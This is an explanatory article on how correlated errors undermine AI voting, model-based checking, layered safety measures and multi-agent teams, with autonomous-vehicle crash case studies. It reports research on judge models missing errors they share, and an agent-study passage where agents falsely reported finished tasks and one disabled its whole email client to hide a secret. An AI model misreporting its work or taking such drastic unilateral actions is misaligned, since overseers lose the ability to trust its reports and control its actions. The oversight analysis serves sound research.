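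This problem had not appeared in a small earlier trial of 10,000 sampled steps, in which two separate runs never failed on the same step. Meyerson and colleagues took this as a sign that errors were largely uncorrelated. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, two independent runs would share, on average, only 0.01 failures in 10,000 steps. Even if dependence made shared failures 50 times as common, the trial would probably have found none.

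One step needed 18 votes. The model repeatedly misidentified the bottom disk on a peg as the top one, so it proposed an illegal move. The wrong answers proposed the same move but wrote the resulting position differently. Answers counted as the same only if both the move and the position matched, so the wrong answers were treated as two rivals, and the right answer eventually won.

This step shows where the method could fail. If the model had made the same mistake in more than half of its answers and described the result identically each time, collecting more votes would have confirmed the error, and one such step in a million would have ruined the run.

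The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting. Every step is nearly identical and has exactly one right answer, the strategy is in the prompt, and the current position contains everything else the model needs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve it without a language model. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and they leave planning to future work. In a first attempt at a less rigid task, a version that divided problems into parts by itself multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers with about 95 per cent accuracy. A vehicle can't use the method in the same way, because repeatedly asking a camera model about the same image adds no information if the obstacle isn't visible in it.

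### One model checking another

Many systems use a second model to review the first one's output. The benefit depends on how often the checker would make the author's mistakes. Suppose both are wrong on a share ε of questions, and the checker works out its own answer and objects if it differs from the author's. Let φ be the correlation between their failures. They are both wrong with probability ε² + φε(1 - ε), so when the author is wrong, the checker is wrong too with probability:

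ε + φ(1 - ε)

If the two give the same wrong answer in a share c of the cases where both are wrong, the checker detects this share of the author's errors:

detection rate = 1 - c(ε + φ(1 - ε))

The table uses ε = 10 per cent and c = 1, as in a yes-or-no question. It gives the expected counts for 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong.

| Correlation φ | Errors detected | Errors missed | False alarms |
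|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 68 | 33 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Half of the objections are justified in every row, so reviewing only the objections wouldn't reveal the difference. To find the missed errors, a developer has to review answers that the checker accepted. The checker detects more errors if wrong answers differ from each other. At φ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, it detects 73 of the 100 errors instead of 45.

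Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but this calculation assumes they are equally hard. A program can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the two proposed factors, even if it could never have found them. Running code may also expose a fault that every model missed when reading it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether models judge similar models too kindly. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions with this formula:

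similarity = (observed agreement - expected agreement)/(1 - expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A similarity of 0 therefore means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers of other models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the official answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of this, because good models tend to resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from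 its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had been right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 to 41 per cent.

This fits the idea that a judge accepts the mistakes it would make itself, although Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation. They didn't report how many errors each judge missed, so the experiment doesn't test the detection formula directly. It does show that choosing a judge from another company isn't enough, because the effect applied to all similar models, not only those from the judge's own family.

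Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on a public leaderboard and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, models used as checkers will miss more of the remaining errors just as those errors become harder for people to find.

### Layers of AI safety measures

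AI developers often combine several safety measures so that one can prevent harm when another fails, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this approach depends heavily on the layers failing independently. If ten layers each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. If one circumstance in 1,000 defeated every layer, the probability that all ten fail would be at least 10⁻³.

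Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, including training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, debates between AI systems judged by a human, and changing a model's internal representations. They considered seven general conditions under which these techniques might fail. One is that developers may reject a technique because of its cost or the resulting loss of performance. Another is that AI capabilities may suddenly jump beyond the level at which a technique works.

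Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of these conditions threaten several techniques at once, but that the techniques also differ notably. Their analysis is theoretical. Nobody has measured how often the techniques fail together, and nobody can yet do so for highly capable future systems. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often choose a technique with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but for the same reasons as the rest. Some techniques are also hard to combine, because they assume different ways of training the model.

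### Choosing models for complementary errors

The same advice applies to choosing models. For example, a model might be wrong on 10 per cent of questions, with a reliable test that can pick out the right answer if either it or a second model finds it. Adding a second model with the same error rate and a failure correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5 per cent of questions unsolved, while adding one that is wrong twice as often but fails independently leaves only 2 per cent.

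A vote has no such test, and accuracy matters more. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if errors are independent, the best group of k models is the k most accurate ones. For correlated models, they propose building the group one model at a time. Each step adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer beyond what the chosen models' answers already provide. They estimate this information from questions with known answers.

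The test of the method used multiple-choice questions converted into true-or-false statements. On medical questions, the most accurate models were mostly from OpenAI, so picking by accuracy put four OpenAI models in the group first. The hidden scores of models from the same family correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. The new method picked two of those four OpenAI models, then added models from Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Google.

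| Test | Best single model | Group chosen by accuracy | Group chosen for new information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical questions, five models | 16.9% wrong | 17.0% wrong | 16.3% wrong |
| General knowledge (MMLU), six models | 15.0% wrong | 14.9% wrong | 14.1% wrong |

The single-model figures come from one run each and the others are averages, so small differences between them mean little. Still, a group chosen by accuracy was hardly better than its best member. Careful selection removed only 6 to 9 errors per 1,000 statements and took five or six times as many calls. The gains were also modest on film reviews, where the average correlation was 0.90.

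Choosing models only because their answers differed worked less well. When accurate models give the same answer, it is mostly because they are right, so a rule that penalised any overlap quickly added models that were right only about two thirds of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that on right-or-wrong tasks, groups of different models beat their average member but not their strongest.

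Differences in models' errors can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller, specialised ones, and the larger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training. On average, the larger models ended up more accurate than either model had been at the start.

In Turkmen and colleagues' tests, adding every available model made the groups perform worse. With all 13 models, the error on general knowledge rose to about 17 per cent, above that of the best single model. Their system learns from examples how likely each pattern of answers is to mean "true". Thirteen true-or-false answers can form 8,192 patterns, but the system had only 8,000 statements to learn from.

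## Do teams of AI agents amplify errors or contain them?

Voting works best when models answer without seeing one another's answers. Many systems instead divide a task among several AI agents and let them exchange messages. Each agent is a language model that can plan, use tools and act over many steps. A message can correct another agent's mistake, but it can also spread a mistake to agents that would not have made it themselves.

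### How a wrong statement spreads

Suppose a fleet of vehicles like the one in the running example shares notes about the road. One agent examines a blurred camera image, gives a 60 per cent probability that the object in the left lane is a plastic bag, and writes "plastic bag in left lane" in the shared notes. A second agent reads the note and marks the lane as safe. A third reports in a summary that the lane is clear. The first agent's note left out the 40 per cent chance of something worse, as happens in a pipeline that passes on only its best guess. Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so the next agent cannot tell from the wording that the note might be wrong.

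*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three causes of such cascades. Agents treat other agents' outputs or retrieved documents as premises, repetition makes a claim more persuasive, and systems store and reuse unverified claims. If every agent got the claim from the same note, treating each repetition as new evidence is double counting, as with the two cars that exchanged distance estimates.

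*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines in measurable terms how a single false claim spreads through a team of agents. An agent has adopted the claim when its own output relies on it, not when it mentions the claim only to reject it. The team has reached a "false consensus" when adoption rises above a set threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

In a simplified calculation, m agents read each message and each accepts the claim with probability a, so one adopter produces an average of m × a new adopters in the next round. With four readers and a = 0.2, that number is 0.8 and the claim dies out. With a = 0.3, it is 1.2, and the tenth round adds about six new adopters for each original one. The product m × a is the loop gain again, applied to agents instead of distances. The calculation describes only the start, because a real team soon runs out of agents that haven't accepted the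 claim.

An error in stored text can persist even if nobody repeats it. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, keeps an agent's instructions and long-term memory in files that the agent can edit. The framework puts the instruction files into the model's context on every turn, so one bad edit to them can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

### Failures in working systems

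In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, chat channels, permanent storage and control of their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The 11 resulting case studies include unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another and agents sharing libellous claims.

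In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A false report of success is particularly harmful in a team because the next agent then has a reason not to check. The remedy is to inspect the files or the mailbox instead of relying on the report.

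Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples. A single counterexample can show that a weakness exists, but they don't estimate how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the study provides little evidence about how errors spread among agents acting without human prompting.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) summarizes a taxonomy of failures by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who examined more than 1,600 traces, or records of agents' steps, from seven software frameworks. The taxonomy has 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The study's annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

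Such a taxonomy records what went wrong in existing runs. MAS-FIRE, a framework that Meiklejohn (2026) describes in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, instead uses fault injection to measure how a team copes. Testers change prompts, rewrite responses or redirect messages to create 15 types of fault, including "blind trust" in another agent's message and "broadcast amplification". Meiklejohn also reports that shared message pools neutralized memory faults. An agent that loses a fact can read it again in the pool, although the pool can also spread incorrect information.

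Paul and Nandy built a taxonomy from 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 from the public issue trackers and post-mortems of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymized company reports. In 34 per cent of the incidents, a failure grew as it passed through later components. In 51 per cent, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every health check. These silent failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

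At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. Queries still went through the old model. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search component kept returning its usual number of documents. A language model turned the irrelevant documents into fluent answers for nine days, until a user complained.

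The incidents are more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a measure of how often it does, so the percentages should be treated with caution. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root cause that had affected users or alerted an engineer, so failures that nobody noticed are missing. The company reports came from a small number of organisations, and most of the public ones concern two popular frameworks. At least one anecdote cannot have happened as told. Results were supposedly lost because a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 and then failed a test for exact equality, but those two values are identical in the standard 64-bit format that Python and TypeScript use for such numbers.

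### Teams and single agents at the same cost

None of these collections shows whether a team fails more often than one agent would on the same task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied language models' shared wrong answers.) They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

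- Independent agents work separately, and the system combines their outputs at the end without cross-checking them.
- Decentralized agents all exchange messages and debate before reaching a consensus.
- Centralized agents work under a coordinator, which assigns subtasks and checks the results.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator and also let the workers exchange some messages directly.

The first version, from December 2025, covered nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. A later revision added tests of eight of the models on two more benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total compute, with an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens to use than an agent working alone.

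| Benchmark | Best reported team result | Worst reported team result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | +9.2% | -35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | +5.6% | -11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | +2% | -19% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | -2% | -15% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | -39.1% | -70.0% |

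These changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. With a coordinator, the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, so the gain of 80.8 per cent is 28 percentage points. With independent agents, it fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent, so the loss of 70 per cent is 40 points. The figures for the two added benchmarks are less certain because each benchmark used only 20 tasks.

The traces explain much of the contrast. In financial analysis, agents could search regulatory filings, news and other sources in parallel, while a single agent had to search them one by one. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A centralized team unnecessarily split the recipe and the inventory between two agents and used up its budget on messages. Much of the loss in PlanCraft may therefore come from the budget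 used on coordination rather than from errors spreading between agents, so a team with a larger budget might lose less.

Kim and colleagues say their most robust finding is that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The threshold is a rough guide, since on Workbench decentralized teams still did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time.

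### What the amplification factors measure

The study's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. In their Google blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Many readers would take this to mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

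That is impossible, because the single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often. Kim and colleagues estimated the factors by analysing the tokens in execution traces, and the revised paper separates this trace-level factor from the ratio of task failure rates. For independent agents, the mean success rates give a failure ratio of (1 - 0.370)/(1 - 0.466) = 1.18.

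| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Mean success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Measured by task failures, independent teams did 18 per cent worse than a single agent, and the other arrangements did about as well as it did. The trace-level factor doesn't correctly rank the teams by success, since decentralized teams have both a higher factor and a higher success rate than centralized ones. It also can't measure how errors spread between agents, because independent agents have the highest factor but never exchange messages. Their mistakes go straight into the combined output.

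The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Centralized teams failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent in financial analysis and 1.66 times as often in PlanCraft, so the same arrangement contained errors on one task and added to them on the other. The mean of 46.6 per cent for single agents equals their average on the four original benchmarks, so it apparently leaves out the two added later.

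Kim and colleagues also used a regression to test whether the trace-level factor helped predict success. In the analysis of 180 combinations, the factor seemed to reduce success more on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007). With all 260 combinations, that effect was no longer significant (p = 0.332). The factor's own effect was not significant either (p = 0.658). If the factor had no effect after accounting for the other variables, chance would produce an estimate at least this large about two times in three. One interaction, between the factor and the single agent's success rate, had a p-value of 0.022 but was not significant after correction for testing many effects.

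The regression is weak evidence that errors don't spread. The researchers used one trace-level factor per arrangement across every benchmark, so the regression can hardly separate that factor's effect from the effects of other fixed features, such as the number of messages. Still, the result means that nobody should multiply a failure rate by 17.2 or 4.4.

The paper gives another, much smaller figure for independent teams, an amplification of 4.6 per cent. It refers to factual errors, which the researchers counted with separate checks for each benchmark:

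error reduction = (single agent's error rate - team's error rate)/single agent's error rate

Independent agents made about 5 per cent more factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose members checked one another's work, directly or through a coordinator, made 22.7 per cent fewer. Yet these teams completed no more tasks on average than a single agent, probably because checking used up budget. Centralized teams needed 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

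### When a coordinator contains errors and when it causes them

A coordinator is well placed to notice when one worker's result contradicts another's or leaves out something the team already knew. In the scaling study, centralized teams failed to use earlier information at a rate of 8.3 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent teams. They also had fewer logical contradictions than independent teams, at 9.1 rather than 16.8 per cent. But hybrid teams, which had extra communication channels, had more misread messages and conflicts over tasks, at 12.4 per cent compared with 1.8 per cent in centralized teams.

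But every worker depends on the coordinator's instructions. If it misreads the task, all the workers can do their parts correctly and the result is still wrong. Suppose a task has four parts and fails if any part is wrong. A coordinator catches and corrects 80 per cent of the workers' errors, but on 2 per cent of tasks it gives everyone the wrong instructions. If the errors are otherwise independent, the failure rates are:

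| Error rate of each worker | Task fails without a coordinator | Task fails with a coordinator |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The coordinator removes most failures when the workers are unreliable, but causes most failures when they are very reliable. The 80 per cent figure is also optimistic if the coordinator and the workers run on the same model, because a checker tends to miss the errors it would make itself.

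Some evidence suggests that strong workers mattered more in practice than a strong coordinator. In the scaling study's web research tasks, centralized teams with strong workers did better than those with a strong coordinator in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers completed 42 per cent of tasks, compared with 32 per cent for teams in which every agent was strong. These results come from a single benchmark, and OpenAI's and Google's centralized teams did worse when they mixed strong and weak models.

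Some checks don't need another language model. Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components and placed a gate after the search component that stopped the process if the average similarity of the retrieved documents fell below 0.62. Such a gate would probably have raised an alarm on the first day at the company whose similarity dropped from 0.78 to 0.41. In the test system, this gate and a second one, which compared answers with the retrieved text, together caught 73 per cent of the silent failures that the researchers inserted. They tested only one system, with faults chosen from their own taxonomy, so the rate could be lower elsewhere.

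Teams can also record where each claim came from. Paul and Nandy report that one false claim could cause widespread failure in the cascade experiments in *From Spark to Fire*. In those experiments, they report, adding a layer that traced the ancestry of claims raised the rate of successful defence from 0.32 to 0.89. In the fleet example, such a record would show that the safe-lane mark and the summary both came from the same blurred image.

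### Does debate correct agents or make them conform?

In a debate, each agent sees the other agents' answers. This can expose a mistake, but models also tend to repeat wrong answers from earlier in a conversation, as the experiments on long chains showed. If agents give up right answers to match the others, they can end up agreeing on a wrong one.

The decentralized teams in the scaling study were debates of this kind, and their results offer little evidence that conformity is a general rule. These teams contradicted themselves less often than independent agents (11.5 against 16.8 per cent) and succeeded slightly more often than single agents. Across the study, statements that contradicted another agent's made up 2.3 per cent of the text in the median successful run and 8.1 per cent in the median failed one. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that agents converge on consistent reasoning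 rather than reinforce one another's errors.

Easy tasks would produce the same pattern, though, because agents agree more when most of them are right from the start. Success was also slightly lower when outputs were very similar, but the correlation was only -0.136, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. Kim and colleagues also cite Smit and colleagues, who found that debate does not reliably beat simpler methods such as taking the most common answer from one model's repeated attempts.

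Measuring conformity requires recording each agent's answer before and after the discussion. Suppose agents give 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and during the debate they correct 60 wrong answers and abandon 40 right ones. Accuracy rises from 80 to 82 per cent, but the final score doesn't show that 40 right answers were lost. A developer who knew this could try to keep them, for example by asking agents to change an answer only when another agent supplies evidence they can check.

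The earlier answers also help developers avoid double counting, because they show whether three agents that agree after a debate reached the same conclusion separately or two of them adopted it from the third.

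## How do small errors add up to a large failure?

A system can fail badly even when none of its components is further off than usual. Suppose ten components each add an error to a vehicle's planned stopping point, and the vehicle hits an obstacle if the errors sum to more than 10 m. Each error averages zero, follows a bell curve and has a standard deviation of 1 m. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is 10 + 90ρ by the propagation law.

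| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the sum | Sum exceeds 10 m |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.2 m | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 m | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 6.1 m | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 9.1 m | 13% |

When the components' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the vehicle fails 64 times as often as it would with independent errors, even though each component is just as accurate. Even a correlation of 0.1, which many developers would ignore, makes failures 14 times as common.

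The individual errors in these failures are mostly unremarkable. Ten errors need to average only 1 m to sum to 10 m, and each component's error exceeds 1 m in about one case in six. At ρ = 0.3, in more than four out of five failures, none of the ten errors exceeds 3 m, so an alarm set at three standard deviations on each component would rarely go off.

### What ordinary cases leave out

A developer could measure ρ to rule this out, but a correlation is an average over all the tested cases, and the failures may come from a few unusual cases. Suppose the ten errors are independent except in heavy rain, which occurs in 1 case in 100 and raises the correlation between every pair to 0.9. Each error's standard deviation stays at 1 m. Over all cases, ρ is then only 0.009, and a developer would need about 50,000 cases to distinguish that from zero for any one pair. But the sum exceeds 10 m in 0.22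 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as with independent errors, and about two thirds of these failures happen in the rain. A developer who tested only in dry weather would find no correlation.

Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme errors to occur together. Statisticians measure it for two errors by setting a high threshold for each, which that error exceeds in a share p of cases. They then calculate the probability that the second error exceeds its threshold when the first does. The coefficient of tail dependence is the value this probability approaches as p shrinks towards zero.

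Two joint distributions can have the same correlation and very different coefficients. For the bell curve (the Gaussian distribution), the coefficient is 0 whenever ρ is below 1. For Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it is:

λ = 2·F₅(-√(5(1 - ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

Here F₅(x) is the probability that a t-distributed value with 5 degrees of freedom falls below x. At ρ = 0.5, λ is about 0.25. The table gives the probability that the second error is extreme when the first one is, with ρ = 0.5 in both columns.

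| Share of cases beyond each threshold | Gaussian | Student t, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

The two distributions look similar except at the extremes. In 10,000 test cases, both errors would exceed their 1-in-1,000 thresholds in 0.5 cases on average under the Gaussian and 2.6 under the t distribution, so a test of that size could easily fail to distinguish the two.

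Multiplying two bell-curve errors by the same random factor, usually close to 1 but occasionally large, can produce the t distribution. The factor could represent fog, which makes every sensor less precise at once. With this shared factor, the coefficient is 0.08 even when ρ = 0. Suppose all ten errors in the earlier example share such a factor but are uncorrelated, and each still has a standard deviation of 1 m. Their sum then exceeds 10 m in 0.55 per cent of cases instead of 0.08 per cent. Part of this increase comes from the heavier tails of the individual errors.

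At ρ = 0.3, by contrast, the t distribution gives 4 per cent, slightly less than the Gaussian's 5. The limit is then only 1.6 standard deviations away. Tail dependence matters most for failures that are supposed to be very rare.

### Thresholds

When the sum of small errors slightly exceeds a limit, it does great harm only if something abrupt happens at that limit. In physical systems, the limit may be an obstacle. In software, it is often the point where a rule selects a different action.

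In the Uber car in Tempe, such a rule suppressed emergency braking for one second. According to the NTSB, it applied if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. After that second, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

Suppose the vehicle in the running example used this rule without the limit on the build-up, and was driving at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 30 m away. The required deceleration is v²/(2d).

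| Estimated distance | Estimated speed | Calculated deceleration | Action |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 30 m (correct) | 20 m/s (correct) | 6.7 m/s² | Brakes at once |
| 29 m | 20 m/s | 6.9 m/s² | Brakes at once |
| 30 m | 20.4 m/s | 6.9 m/s² | Brakes at once |
| 29 m | 20.4 m/s | 7.2 m/s² | Waits one second |

During that second, the vehicle travels 20 m. It is then 10 m from the obstacle and would need to brake at 20 m/s², about twice what its brakes can do. Either error alone would be harmless, but together they cause a crash. Both errors make the situation look more dangerous than it is, so with an ordinary planner the vehicle would brake slightly too hard.

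### Tight coupling

Errors do less damage if there is time to correct them. Engineers call components tightly coupled when each step follows the last so quickly or automatically that nobody can intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the theory, a normal accident differs from an ordinary component failure because the operators cannot understand events as they happen.

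Extra safeguards don't necessarily solve this, because they also add complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. Perrow saw a similar trade-off in how organisations are run. Local decision-making loosens the coupling but makes the organisation more complex, while central control does the reverse.

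Other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. These "high reliability" organisations let people on the spot make decisions but train them towards common goals. Shrivastava and colleagues, whom Williams and Yampolskiy cite, tried to reconcile the two views by considering time. Safety practices tend to slip after a long run without accidents, which leaves the system poorly prepared for a sudden event that demands close coordination. They also noted that an accident can be inevitable in theory but take longer to occur than the system will be in use. Developers therefore can't use Perrow's argument to predict how often a system will fail, but it is a good reason to build in time for correction wherever a delay would do little harm.

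### Many small errors or one large one?

An investigator who looks for small errors after an accident will nearly always find some, because every uneventful trip has them too. Any accident can therefore be explained as the result of small errors adding up. Disaster incubation theory, which holds that organisations drift gradually towards disaster, has drawn a similar complaint. Williams and Yampolskiy report that supporters of Perrow's theory considered it useful only in hindsight.

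To distinguish a combination of small errors from one dominant fault, an investigator can replay the accident with one component's output corrected at a time. In the ten-error example, three different failures would give these results:

| Errors | Sum | After correcting the largest error | After correcting one of the others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One of 8 m and nine of 0.33 m | 11 m | 3 m, safe | 10.7 m, still fails |
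| Ten of 1.1 m | 11 m | 9.9 m, safe | 9.9 m, safe |
| Ten of 1.3 m | 13 m | 11.7 m, still fails | 11.7 m, still fails |

If only one correction would have prevented the accident, one error was dominant. If any of several corrections would have prevented it, or if no single one would, the combination mattered. In the middle row, correcting any one of the ten errors would have prevented the accident, so showing this for one error doesn't make it the main cause.

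To tell whether the errors coincided by chance, an investigator needs records of ordinary trips as well as replays. These records show how often each error occurs and whether the errors occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Few accident reports include such records.

### Tempe, component by component

The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash describes what each part of the system did and what Uber changed afterwards.

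| Component | Before the crash | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | New way of merging sensor data |
| Tracking | Dropped an object's history when its label changed | Keeps the history |
| Path predictor | Did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk | Treats this as a possible goal |
| Emergency rule | Suppressed braking for one second and never braked hard only to soften an impact | No suppression, and brakes hard to soften an impact |
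| Volvo's emergency braking | Switched off | Switched on |
| Human supervision | One operator, with cameras that supervisors rarely checked | Two operators, with automatic monitoring of attention |

Several separate corrections would probably have prevented the crash. In most of Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which classified her as a pedestrian 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This version contained several changes, so the simulation doesn't show which was decisive.

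Removing the one-second suppression would not have prevented the crash. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m away and travelling at 43 mph. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car would still have hit at more than 30 mph if it had braked within this limit, compared with the actual 39 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

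The Tempe crash therefore had several causes, but they weren't all small or independent. The system never recognised the person crossing the road as a pedestrian, which was a large error. The prediction errors also had a common cause, because the design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators reported meeting such pedestrians routinely, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, yet this gap in the design had apparently done little harm until other safeguards were missing too. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one.

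### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

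| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| -2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| -2.0 s | The Cruise car stops tracking her continuously |
| -0.78 s | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead |
| -0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
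| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car failed twice, for different reasons. The first failure was the collision. When the pedestrian entered the lane, the car needed to decelerate at about 5 m/s² to stop in time, which its brakes could do. When the software gave its command about half a second later, only 2 m remained and the car needed to decelerate at about 17 m/s².

Investigators and critics disagree about whether the car should have reacted sooner. According to Carrier Management (2024), the commissioned investigation found that the car could not have predicted the accident. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Koopman concludes from this tracking that the car could have anticipated the accident, because the predicted paths of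 the pedestrian and the Nissan pointed to a possible collision almost five seconds before the impact. The software did not consider collisions between other road users. Exponent itself listed as a contributing factor the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane.

The second failure, the dragging, began with an error that passed from one component to the next. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. According to a passage of Exponent's report quoted by The Autopian, the tracking data therefore no longer matched her real position, and the collision detector placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the type of impact helped determine whether the car stayed put or pulled out of traffic. The position error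 thus led the car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed put.

Another error also favoured pulling over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Koopman says a mapping error contributed to the decision to move. The errors were aligned in the strict sense, because one concerned the pedestrian's position and the other the car's own, and both favoured pulling over.

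Correcting the collision detector would have been enough to prevent the dragging, since Cruise told regulators that the car would have stayed where it was with the updated detector. It is less clear whether correcting the map would have prevented it. The dragging is therefore closer to a case of a dominant fault than the Tempe crash was, although the fault could do harm only in an unusual situation. Cruise estimated that this subsystem could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of test driving would have had at most a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

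The coupling was also extremely tight. The car moved off again one twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Since the car was stationary, waiting would at worst have blocked a lane. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote staff to move. One safeguard did help by stopping the car when the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, though the software never recognised that someone was underneath. Without that safeguard, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

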